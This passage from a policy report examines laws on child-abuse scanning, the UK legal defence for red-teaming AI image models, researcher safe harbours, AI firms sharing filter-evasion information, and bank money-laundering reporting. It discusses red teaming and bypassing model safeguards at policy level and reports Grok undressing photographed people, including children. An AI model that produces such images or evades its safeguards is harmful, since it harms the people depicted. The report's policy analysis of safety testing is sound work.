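| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data to calculate |

Google's error rate for 2024 is based on 10 mistakes among 1,834 matches. Meta's is probably too low because it includes only errors that users contested. Yubo's is much higher because its software has to classify unfamiliar conversations and images.

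The difference in false alarms between a list and a classifier grows with the volume of messages. If a classifier wrongly flagged one innocent item in 100,000, it would produce 96,000 false alarms over Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, several times the number of real cases Microsoft found. Human reviewers could rule out most of them, but they would have to look at 96,000 private pictures or messages.

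Critics also point out that only 106,353 of Germany's 205,728 tips in 2024, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law. Meister's description of the others as false reports goes too far, because American firms send their reports to an American organisation, and a picture can be properly reported there without being a crime in Germany. Even so, German police received about 100,000 tips that year about conduct that was not criminal under German law.

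The IWF replies that automated matching is not surveillance, since nobody sees a message unless the software flags it, and a hash list can only confirm whether an image matches a known one. It also argues that victims have a privacy interest too, because each new copy of an image exposes them again. In response to Parliament's narrower version, it points out that lists of known images exist only because someone found those images when they were new. A system that scans only existing suspects would also rarely discover an unknown offender.

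The reply is strong for hash matching with a carefully kept list but weaker for classifiers, which do have to interpret what people send. The IWF's further claim that no government could turn the tools on political opponents depends on who controls the list, since the software will match whatever hashes are on it. The law limits this risk by restricting the purpose of the scanning and having data protection authorities supervise it.

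Governments also disagreed about encryption. The exclusion covers communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to exclude upload prevention too, since the software would check a picture shortly before encrypting it. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France called the wording very broad and expressed serious concern, but voted for the law so that reports could resume.

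### What the Commission's figures can support

The Commission's second review, which covers 2022 to 2024, settles little of this argument, even though firms and governments have had to report statistics for five years.

Only five firms reported: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. LinkedIn processed more than 22 million images in 2024 and identified one as abuse material. Other services clearly detect abuse too, since the Czech authorities received reports from 57 providers that year. Three of the five firms did not say how much data they processed. The law requires firms to report the errors of hash matching separately from those of other tools, but none did, and they calculated their error ratios in different ways. The Commission adopted a standard reporting form only in November 2024, near the end of the reporting period, and the firms did not use it.

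Governments' data were no better. Portugal supplied no count of reports for any year. Poland counted 9,293 reports in 2024, while NCMEC lists 79,174 for Poland. Italy counted 9,001, while NCMEC lists 75,274. The figures for children are even harder to interpret. Austria identified 6 children in 2024 from NCMEC's reports. Germany gave a figure of 19,344, which includes cases with no connection to the internet.

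The review shows that scanning detects a lot of material, that a few firms account for most of it, and that reports from messaging services have fallen steeply. It can't measure how many children the scanning protected or establish what would have happened without the derogation, so it doesn't establish whether the intrusion was proportionate. The Commission takes no position on how firms and governments have interpreted the law.

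The 2026 law repeats the reporting duty, with a standard form due by November 2026, this time before the first reports. But the next review is due on 1 February 2028, only two months before the derogation expires, so legislators may have to decide what replaces the derogation before they have had time to read the review.

### Where the law goes further than permission

Britain's duty to scan reached small sites such as Pixeldrain. The EU's permission would have had little effect on them, because a site that doesn't want to scan gains nothing from being allowed to. Ofcom avoided most of the conflict over private messages by limiting its hash-matching code to public content. Its unused power to require accredited technology would extend to private messages, but any attempt to use it there would reopen the argument.

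The EU considered requiring services to scan private messages but has been retreating from the idea. In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent regulation under which a court or an independent authority could order a service to detect grooming and abuse material, including new images. Parliament's position of November 2023 limited these orders to suspects and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council dropped the orders altogether. Its version would require services to assess and reduce their risks and would make the voluntary permission permanent. Negotiations were continuing when the temporary derogation returned in July 2026, so mandatory scanning remains possible but unlikely.

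American law requires a provider that learns of apparent child abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC, but the reporting statute states that it does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material. A large provider that wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law also protects providers from most lawsuits over the reports they make.

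On paper this gives firms a reason not to scan, because a firm that never looks has nothing to report. Yet NCMEC received 21 million reports in 2020, mostly from firms that had chosen to scan. Some large American firms evidently have other reasons to look, such as protecting their reputation and keeping abusers off their services.

Congress has a constitutional reason not to make scanning compulsory. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, which means the police need a warrant for most criminal searches. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own systems for its own purposes, and prosecutors can normally use evidence of a crime that the company finds and reports. But if the government requires the search, the company may count as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to the company too. Because a scan of everybody's messages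 has no warrant, judges could exclude the images it found and much of what the police discovered by following them up, and guilty defendants might go free.

Courts have relied on this distinction. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a defendant argued that the internet firm AOL had acted as a government agent when its software matched an image in an email. A federal appeals court disagreed because the law required AOL to report what it found but let it choose whether to scan.

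A law that permits searches without requiring them can still bring them under the Fourth Amendment. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to give workers some drug and alcohol tests and permitted them to give others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had overridden state laws and union contracts that stood in the way and had made clear that it wanted the tests and a share of the results. It then upheld the tests as a reasonable safety precaution. Mass scanning to gather evidence for prosecutions would be harder to defend on that ground.

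The argument against compulsory scanning isn't conclusive. The Supreme Court has held that a sniff by a drug-detection dog is not a search when it can reveal only illegal drugs, and one could say the same of a hash match, which reveals only whether a picture is on a list of illegal ones. That reasoning does not extend to a classifier that reads conversations. The risk also depends on what the law requires after a match. If a service only had to block the known image, a court's objection would affect few convictions. If it also had to report the sender, every resulting prosecution would be open to challenge. The same would apply to a law that compelled AI companies to search users' conversations with a chatbot for signs of crime.

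## Allow AI model tests that would otherwise be crimes

Developers usually test an AI model for misuse by attempting the misuse themselves, a practice known as red teaming. Testing whether an image model will produce child abuse images can therefore create them. Creating or possessing such images is a crime in Britain, even if the child is computer-generated and the developer has good intentions.

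Developers have therefore relied on substitutes. They can check that a filter refuses a list of forbidden requests, or search the training data for known abuse images by hash matching. They can also test whether a model draws both adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children and, if so, infer that it could combine them. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, calls such methods indirect and imperfect in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. A filter check covers only the wordings the tester thought of. It doesn't show what the model would draw if someone got past the filter, or removed it from a model whose files anyone can download.

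Offenders experiment without such limits. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse*, 2026).

### The British testing defence

In November 2025 the British government proposed to let selected organisations run these tests. That proposal led to sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. They provide for a defence, so the test still fits the definition of the crime but a tester who meets the conditions is not guilty.

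Section 111 protects nobody by itself. It gives a senior minister the power to create the defence, and four things must happen before a tester can rely on it:

1. The minister drafts regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities where the subject falls within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve them.
3. The minister authorises particular people or organisations to test, usually with conditions.
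4. The tester keeps to the conditions.

No regulations or authorised testers appear to have been announced by early December 2026. Until they exist, a developer who produces an abuse image during a test runs the same risk of prosecution as before the Act.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers left so much to regulations because AI changes quickly, the conditions will be technical, and the list of testers may need prompt changes. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on each authorisation, which the memorandum describes as essentially a contractual or regulatory process. Using regulations makes the scheme easier to update, but testers have had to wait for a second round of lawmaking.

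Under section 111, a tester may investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary technology could be used for that purpose. The offences in section 112 include making, showing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. They also include possessing a manual on child abuse, so a tester could check whether a chatbot gives advice on grooming. An earlier version of the bill covered only image generators built for child abuse. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) presented the wider list as protecting adults as well as children.

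The list matters most for groups that study models made by offenders. The Act creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", a program or service made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, keeping a copy of such a model for study could be a crime, although the offence has its own defence for people preventing or investigating crime. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers can use the testing defence to let organisations hold these models.

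The defence has limits that regulations can't remove. It covers the listed crimes but not civil claims, so a person whose likeness appeared in a test image might still sue. It also doesn't give testers a right to examine a company's model. A charity could download and test an openly published model, but it would need the developer's cooperation to test one that runs only on the developer's computers.

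The government also intends to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. This reduces the chance of a leak, or of an offender posing as a tester. But most small developers will probably have to find an authorised tester or go without testing.

### Permission or duty

Child-protection groups welcomed the defence but called for mandatory testing. In *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, a policy manager at the NSPCC, a British children's charity, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional". The IWF wants the law to require an assessment before any AI system goes on sale. It has an interest in the scheme because ministers have named it as a likely authorised tester, but it would have that role even if testing were only permitted.

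In the House of Lords, the upper chamber, the independent member Baroness Kidron tried to require providers of online services, including generative AI models, to assess how likely people were to use them to create child abuse images. Her first version was Amendment 266, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). A provider that found a risk would have had to agree steps to reduce it with Ofcom if the Online Safety Act covered the service, and otherwise with the National Crime Agency, the police body for serious crime. The agency could have fined a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

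The draft penalised providers that failed to agree or carry out the steps, but a provider had to take those steps only if its own assessment had found a risk. A firm could have avoided the penalties by doing a careless assessment, much as a file-sharing site can escape Ofcom's recommendation on hash matching by rating itself low-risk.

Kidron returned in March 2026 with Amendment 209 to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. The amendment gave providers 14 days to act on a risk and required services under the Online Safety Act to report it to Ofcom within two working days. In the debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Kidron said of the testing defence that "this new measure is permission, not obligation". Another member said that a legal duty to assess the risk would greatly help parents suing a provider for damages.

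Ministers gave several reasons for refusing:

- The duty would burden Ofcom and the National Crime Agency, and police resources were better spent on protecting children and arresting offenders.
- It would duplicate the Online Safety Act and so create legal uncertainty.
- A separate government amendment would extend that Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots, whose providers would then have to reduce the risk.
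- The testing defence would already reassure firms that wanted to test their safeguards.

The opposition's spokesman shared the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a firm did only a superficial one. Kidron replied that Parliament usually passes a power and leaves the guidance to Ofcom and the government. This was fair, because ministers were asking Parliament to accept the testing defence on the same terms.

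The duplication argument is strong only for services that the Online Safety Act covers. Some chatbots fell outside the Act, so ministers were extending it. Kidron said officials had described the extension as covering only chatbots, which would leave out other image models, and the minister did not show that it went further. The dispute over chatbots continued into April, when Kidron asked the Lords to insist on other amendments (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament did not add Amendment 209 to the image-generator offence.

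Both sides spoke as if assessing and testing were nearly the same, but a firm could have done the assessment Amendment 209 required without generating any images. A duty to test models by trying to generate abuse images would need the permission first. It would also need either many more testers than the government plans to authorise or a few specialist bodies that test everyone's models. The delay in bringing the permission into use therefore also delays any such duty.

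Testing before release has limits under either rule. AISI warns that offenders will keep modifying models after release, especially those they can run on their own computers, and that checks on the original model cannot fully prevent this.

### The American proposals

American federal law bans possessing a computer-made image that is indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child in a sexual act, or an image altered to show an identifiable child in one. It has no exception for testing AI. A person who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a defence, but a serious test might produce hundreds. Prosecutors may be unlikely to charge a company that was trying to make its model safer, but the company's lawyers can't promise that they won't.

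Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, has proposed a safe harbour for developers who test in good faith. Pfefferkorn made the case in a New York Times opinion article in January 2026, citing a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the previous weeks, Grok had altered photographs at users' request to undress the people in them, including some children. Pfefferkorn argues that developers can't reliably prevent a model's harmful behaviour if the law deters them from testing for it.

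The argument is sound for developers that want to test, but Grok is a poor example. Most of the people in the pictures were adults. The law on child abuse images did not prevent a tester from uploading a photograph of a consenting colleague and asking Grok to remove the clothes, which could have revealed the problem. The company had also marketed sexual content as a feature, launching a "spicy" setting for its image generator in 2025. It restricted edits to photographs of real people only after public anger and pressure from regulators.

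The case is better evidence for the objection that permission alone is not enough, because a firm with little interest in safety will not use it. Even if testing had carried no legal risk, xAI would have needed a reason to delay or weaken a popular feature after a bad result. A safe harbour would still have removed an excuse for not testing.

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in July 2025. It covers the images used to train models rather than the images models produce. The bill would direct NIST, the government's standards agency, to write voluntary good practice for keeping abuse images out of training data, and would limit the liability of developers who followed it. Stanford researchers have found abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. But a model that has never seen an abuse image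 may still be able to produce one by combining other things it has learned. Developers would therefore still need to test their models, and the bill would not remove the legal obstacle to doing so. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

If Congress went further and required these tests, the Fourth Amendment problem with compulsory scanning would not arise, because a developer that tests its own model before release is not searching anyone's messages.

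### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers may hesitate to run even a lawful test, because most developers' terms of service forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to try to do. The company can close the researcher's account or sue.

Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research critical of it. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was punishing the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent months defending itself. In Parliament, Kidron drew on the group's later reports on AI for an amendment against supplying chatbots without a proper risk assessment,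 according to Parallel Parliament.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and more than twenty co-authors proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Developers would also promise not to close researchers' accounts for such testing, or at least to provide an independent appeal. Companies object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. To address this, Longpre and his co-authors suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or judging afterwards whether the person reported what they found and kept it from spreading.

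A change in the law may not remove this obstacle if it targets the wrong rule. American researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. The Office refused in October 2024, partly because it thought the difficulty came from companies' control over accounts rather than from that law. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute. But the policy is about security flaws, and it is unclear how far it covers testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice. It also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

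If legislators want independent tests, they will probably need to limit what the terms of service can forbid, and in some cases give approved researchers a right of access. A right of access would be a duty on developers rather than a permission for researchers.

### Sharing security information between rivals

Competition law bars rivals from making agreements that restrict competition, and in the United States those harmed can claim three times their losses. AI companies that want to warn one another about an attacker, or about wording that gets past their filters, therefore have to consider whether doing so is legal.

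Sharing most warnings seems to carry little antitrust risk. The American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details of a threat are very different from prices or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts such sharing, but Congress wrote it for attacks on computer systems. The exemption may not cover a prompt that tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, because such a prompt harms the public more than the company's computers.

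Companies have shared information despite uncertainty about competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The uncertainty may still lead lawyers to limit what their companies share.

The risk is greater if companies agree on what to do with the information. Three developers that learn of the same flaw and separately decide to delay a release have probably broken no rule. But if they promise one another to delay, they have agreed to limit what they sell, and a court would ask whether safety required it. Written guidance could settle most of the easier cases with little effort by listing the technical information that companies may exchange and excluding prices, customers and release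 dates. Companies would need a specific exemption to agree on delays, preferably with a public authority present when they do so.

### A checklist for a good permission

These questions apply to any law that permits a risky test, and the British defence already answers some of them.

- Who qualifies? Section 111 protects only people whom the minister authorises. That suits tests that create abuse images. Ordinary safety research needs a broader rule, based on how researchers behave, because few of them could obtain a minister's approval. The criteria should be public in both cases, and a small developer should be able to hire an authorised tester.
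- Which acts does it cover? Making a test image is of little use if the tester can't store it briefly, show it to the engineer who must fix the model or report it to a regulator. Section 112 covers making, possessing and showing images, but the regulations will have to settle how far each tester may go. An international company also needs to know whether moving a file to a colleague abroad breaks the law there.
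- What records must testers keep? Section 111 does not require any, though the conditions can. A useful log would give the model version, the requests tried, the result, everyone who saw an image and the date of its destruction. Hospitals' reluctance to adopt electronic records after court rules changed suggests a further point: the law should state in advance whether a victim's lawyer can obtain the log. Yearly totals would show whether anyone was using the permission.
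- Who supervises? British ministers can set conditions, charge fees to pay for monitoring, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations can also make a breach of conditions a crime punishable by a fine. In the November 2025 debate Hanson promised "rigorous oversight", but the Act doesn't name an inspector. The inspector should be independent of the developers and able to visit without notice.
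- When does it end? Section 111 has no end date. The EU's derogation for scanning messages had one, and firms lost their clear legal cover when politicians missed it. It is safer to make each authorisation expire after a year or two unless the tester earns a renewal, and to set a date for reviewing the law without letting it lapse automatically.

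## Protect or compel: bank screening for money laundering

Criminals launder money by passing it through accounts and companies until it looks like honest income. Banks are well placed to notice this, and American law gives them both a duty and a permission to share their suspicions. A bank must report a suspicious customer to the government, but it can choose whether to warn another bank. The law protects it from lawsuits in both cases.

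### From a transaction to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require US banks to check who their customers are, including the main owners of a company that opens an account. Banks must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Most countries have similar rules because they follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body.

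A bank decides how closely to watch an account based on what it learns about the customer. Banks in Singapore typically review high-risk customers every year and low-risk customers every three to five years, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026).

Staff could not read every payment, so software sifts them first. An invented case shows the steps:

1. A café usually deposits about $4,000 in cash a week. Over ten days it makes six deposits of $9,500 and sends most of the money abroad.
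2. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so the software has a rule that looks for repeated deposits just below that amount. The café's deposits trigger an alert.
3. An analyst compares the deposits with what the bank knows. If the café had a stall at a music festival that week, the analyst closes the alert.
4. If nothing explains the deposits, an investigator examines the account's history and decides whether there is reason for suspicion.
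5. The bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report with a written account of the facts, normally within 30 days of detecting them. It must not tell the café.

If the café later found out and sued for breach of confidence, the safe harbour would protect the bank. A bank that fails to report can face heavy penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, almost all of it on TD Bank.

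TD Bank had monitoring software, but the US Justice Department found that the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring from 2018 to April 2024. The duty to monitor applied throughout, so even under a long-standing mandate with heavy penalties, a company can install a measure and leave it largely unused until somebody checks.

### How many reports there are, and how many help

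Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for calendar 2025. The different periods don't seem enough to explain the gap, but both counts show a rise.

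No official figure exists for the share of reports that prove useful. FinCEN's survey of people who search its database found that 91% considered the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. About 1,400 users responded, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The survey also doesn't measure the share of useful reports, since a detective can find the database valuable even if most of its reports are worthless.

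How useful bank reports appear to be to the FBI depends on whether one counts investigations or reports. Between 15% and 48% of the FBI's active investigations, depending on the type of crime, had links to suspicious activity or cash reports in 2025. But only about 20,000 of that year's suspicious activity reports, roughly 0.4% of the total, named a subject of those investigations. Other agencies also use the reports, and some reports become relevant years later, so 0.4% is far too low an estimate of the share that are useful.

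The tax authority's criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases that year, but only 11.7% of their new investigations began with a bank's filing. Investigators apparently use the reports more to add to cases they already have than to find new ones. They are also searching more often, with 3.9 million searches in 2025 compared with an average of 2.6 million a year from 2023 to 2025 (IRS 2026).

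A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, covered 19 institutions. They reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 24 in 25 alerts led to no report. Among banks that kept track, the median share of reports that prompted a follow-up from law enforcement was 4%. The institute wants lighter rules, and police can use a report without contacting the bank that wrote it, so the share they used was probably higher. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further.

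### A permission beside the duty

A launderer who spreads money over five banks may look harmless to each of them. Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, deals with this in two ways. Under section 314(a), FinCEN sends banks the names of people whom investigators suspect of laundering or terrorism, and the banks must search their records for those names. Section 314(b) lets financial institutions share information with one another. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes section 314(b) as a safe harbour for sharing meant to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity. To qualify, an institution must register, check that its counterpart has registered, and keep the information secure.

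In fiscal 2025 the compulsory searches covered 13,887 institutions, which returned 64,259 matches. Just over 7,200 institutions had registered for voluntary sharing. The two groups don't overlap exactly, but by a rough comparison about half the institutions had registered, more than twenty years after Congress allowed such sharing.

Registering is closer to having a measure installed than to using it. FinCEN also counts the institutions that mention section 314(b) in their suspicious activity reports, which is a better guide to use:

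| Period | Registered institutions | Institutions citing 314(b) in reports | Reports citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 1,033 | – |
| 2019 | over 7,000 | 1,236 | – |
| 2020 | – | 1,523 | – |
| Fiscal 2024 | over 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 |
| Fiscal 2025 | over 7,200 | over 1,690 | over 65,480 |

FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* gives the 2019 registration figure, a later edition gives the counts for 2018 to 2020, and FinCEN (2025) gives those for fiscal 2024. Registration has barely grown since 2019. The number of institutions citing the section rose by about two thirds between 2018 and 2024 and then stopped rising, but the number of reports citing it rose by 36% in the last year, so a fairly steady group of users is sharing more. Only about 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports mention the section. Some institutions may share without saying so in a report, which would make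 these figures too low.

Part of the reluctance comes from doubt about what the safe harbour covers. The statute refers to terrorism and money laundering, but banks mostly want to warn one another about fraud. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that many banks held back because they were not confident the law would protect them. On 12 June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance that a bank may share information about suspected fraud under the safe harbour. No court has tested that interpretation, and it gives a cautious lawyer less comfort than explicit wording in the statute would. Some experts think Congress needs to settle the question.

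Bank regulators then promoted the guidance. In July the OCC, which regulates national banks, issued a notice whose title, *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026), makes clear that banks still have a choice. But *Beyond AML*, by the law firm Sidley, concludes from a July letter by another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, that regulators now expect banks to use the safe harbour more widely. Because regulators inspect banks every year or so, this expectation has some of the force of a duty, though a bank can't be fined for ignoring it. FinCEN's figures for 2026 and 2027 should show whether it raises participation.

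### Singapore's COSMIC: a duty that has not arrived

Singapore planned to permit banks to share information at first and require it later. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a platform called COSMIC on 1 April 2024 with six large commercial banks. The banks may use it to share information about customers who show several warning signs. It covers the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

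The platform has three kinds of message, each with a higher threshold than the one before. A bank can ask another bank about a customer they share, volunteer information about a customer, or place an alert that all the participants can see. Banking secrecy would normally prevent this, so Parliament passed a law to allow it. MAS's *Explanatory Brief for Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2023) sets out the safe harbour, which makes a bank immune from civil claims if it shares information with reasonable care, in good faith and within the thresholds.

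MAS intended from the start to make some sharing compulsory. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information*, a law firm's summary of the original consultation, describes a voluntary first phase to let banks get used to the system. The Paypers' *MAS to launch an information sharing platform for banks in Singapore* says this phase would last two years, after which sharing would become mandatory in high-risk cases. According to Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*, an MAS spokesperson said at the launch that the voluntary phase would let participants deal with operational problems first.

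COSMIC's first two years ended in April 2026, and sharing still appears to be voluntary. In May the government said it would extend COSMIC to significant cases and other major banks, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. A minister, Alvin Tan, addressed Parliament about COSMIC on 5 August (CNA, *Alvin Tan on role of COSMIC*, 2026). Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS plans to cover more banks and risks within two years, but its report does not mention compulsory sharing.

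In the first year of the voluntary phase, the six banks filed 461 additional suspicious transaction reports because of COSMIC. The reports covered more than 1.6 billion Singapore dollars (about 1.2 billion US dollars), an average of about 3.5 million Singapore dollars each. The banks also closed 1,152 accounts and put 91 customers under closer watch without reporting them.

According to FATF's evaluation, MAS began working closely with the country's largest banks and its digital banks in 2022, requiring each to draw up a plan with measurable steps for improving its controls. Data analysis under that programme led to 270 reports in the second quarter of 2022 and 2,694 in the same quarter of 2024. Supervisory pressure under an existing duty thus produced almost six times as many reports in one quarter as voluntary sharing did in a whole year. The two do different jobs, since COSMIC covers only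 three risks and may find networks that no single bank could see. Even so, MAS seems to have had less need for compulsory sharing than it expected in 2021, because it could get banks to act through the duty they already had.

The choice of participants probably matters as much as the choice of rule. Leon Perera, an opposition member of Parliament at the time, argued in *On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill* that the six banks had the least to lose from turning customers away and the most resources for investigating them. Smaller private and offshore banks might have gained more from the information. FATF also recommends extending the platform beyond the few commercial banks now on it. Because the six banks were willing and helped to design the system, their participation is weak evidence of how many others would volunteer.

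Sharing can also hurt innocent customers, because a mistaken alert that reaches every bank could leave a small business without an account anywhere. MAS cites this risk as a reason to expand the platform carefully. Compulsory sharing would increase the risk, because banks would have to pass on suspicions they now keep to themselves.

Britain and the EU have also chosen to permit banks to share information rather than require it. Since January 2024 the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has let banks and some other firms share customer information to prevent economic crime, directly or through an intermediary, without facing claims for breach of confidence. Data protection law still applies. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, will let firms form partnerships to share information once supervisors have checked the safeguards.

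### Crying wolf

A bank that reports an innocent customer bears only the cost of writing the report, because the safe harbour protects it from liability to the customer, but it may face a large fine if it fails to report a launderer. Előd Takáts, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, concluded in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007) that if the fines are high enough, banks report transactions they barely suspect, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

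A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a customer is laundering money, *q* the chance that the authorities discover a launderer whom the bank failed to report, *F* the fine, and *c* the cost of a report. The bank reports when the expected fine exceeds that cost:

***p* × *q* × *F* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*q* × *F*)**

Suppose a report costs $200 and the authorities discover 2% of unreported launderers. With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports anyone whose chance of being a launderer is above 200 / (0.02 × 1,000,000), which is 1%. A $10 million fine cuts that threshold to 0.1%.

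Suppose the bank's software flags 10,000 customers. Of these, 100 look highly suspicious and each have a 30% chance of being launderers, 900 look odd and each have a 3% chance, and 9,000 look slightly unusual and each have a 0.3% chance. The police have time to investigate 100 reports and choose them at random.

| Fine | Threshold for reporting | Reports | Launderers reported | Launderers the police find |
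|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $1 million | 1% | 1,000 | 57 | about 6 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 84 | about 1 |

The higher fines bring in more launderers' names, but the police find fewer launderers. A fine of zero would be no better, because in Takáts's model banks monitor accounts only for fear of the fine. The best fine is therefore somewhere in between. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $1,800 would raise the cost of a report to $2,000 and bring the threshold under a $1 million fine back to 10%, without reducing the penalty for missing a launderer.

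Paperwork can lead banks to report more. If a bank must write a $150 memo to justify each decision not to report, reporting costs only $50 more than staying silent, and the threshold under the $1 million fine falls from 1% to 0.25%. This is one reason an apparently minor change in October 2025 may matter. FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they need not document a decision not to file, and that a transaction near $10,000 is not suspicious for that reason alone.

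The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts noted that American reports rose sharply after penalties increased in the early 2000s, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the model, but the FBI was also moving agents from financial crime to terrorism in those years, which would have reduced prosecutions anyway. Reports on cannabis businesses are a clearer case of a legal duty generating paperwork. Cannabis remains illegal under federal law in most circumstances, so banks file reports even on businesses that state law allows. About 80% of these reports record only that the customer is a cannabis business, with no suspicious activity, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

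By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in a study for the Bank of Italy that Italian banks filed more reports after the authorities inspected them, and that the increase included high-quality reports as well as defensive ones. Inspections may work better than larger fines because an inspector can criticise a bank for careless reports as well as missing ones.

Supervisors also reply that nobody has to read the reports in a queue, because they are stored in a searchable database. Users searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Millions of reports on other people don't much slow an investigator who searches for a suspect's name, and a seemingly trivial report may supply a missing address or business partner. In the example, police who could rank the 10,000 reports by suspicion would still find the 30 launderers in the top group, whatever the fine.

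So over-reporting does little harm to investigations when investigators already have a name to look up, but a lot when they rely on reports to learn whom to investigate. The tax investigators' figures suggest that American agencies mostly start with a name. Better software for ranking reports would reduce the harm further. But banks would still bear the costs, and the reports would still intrude on millions of customers who did nothing wrong and will never learn that their bank reported them.

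A duty can also produce too few reports of the right kind. FATF found that Singapore received too few reports from digital token firms, and too few about laundering through trade, given the risks. Two casinos filed 88% of the reports from businesses outside finance. Firms seem to report what they can easily detect, and a general duty to report suspicion doesn't help them recognise the harder cases.

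### Why a better tool can be a legal risk

A mandate gives firms a reason to buy monitoring software, but it may discourage them from replacing it. Suppose a bank tests a program that learns patterns from past cases instead of applying fixed rules, and the program finds 500 suspicious customers whom the old system missed. The bank then has evidence that its reporting was incomplete. Examiners could criticise the old controls, order an expensive review of several years of transactions, or impose a penalty. A bank that never ran the test would have no such evidence. Hospitals faced a similar problem with electronic records, which lawyers could obtain for lawsuits.

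Cost adds to the problem, because a careful bank will pay to run a learning system alongside its fixed rules until its regulator is satisfied. Fixed rules are easy to explain to an examiner, but a bank has to show that a learning system works and why it flagged one customer and not another.

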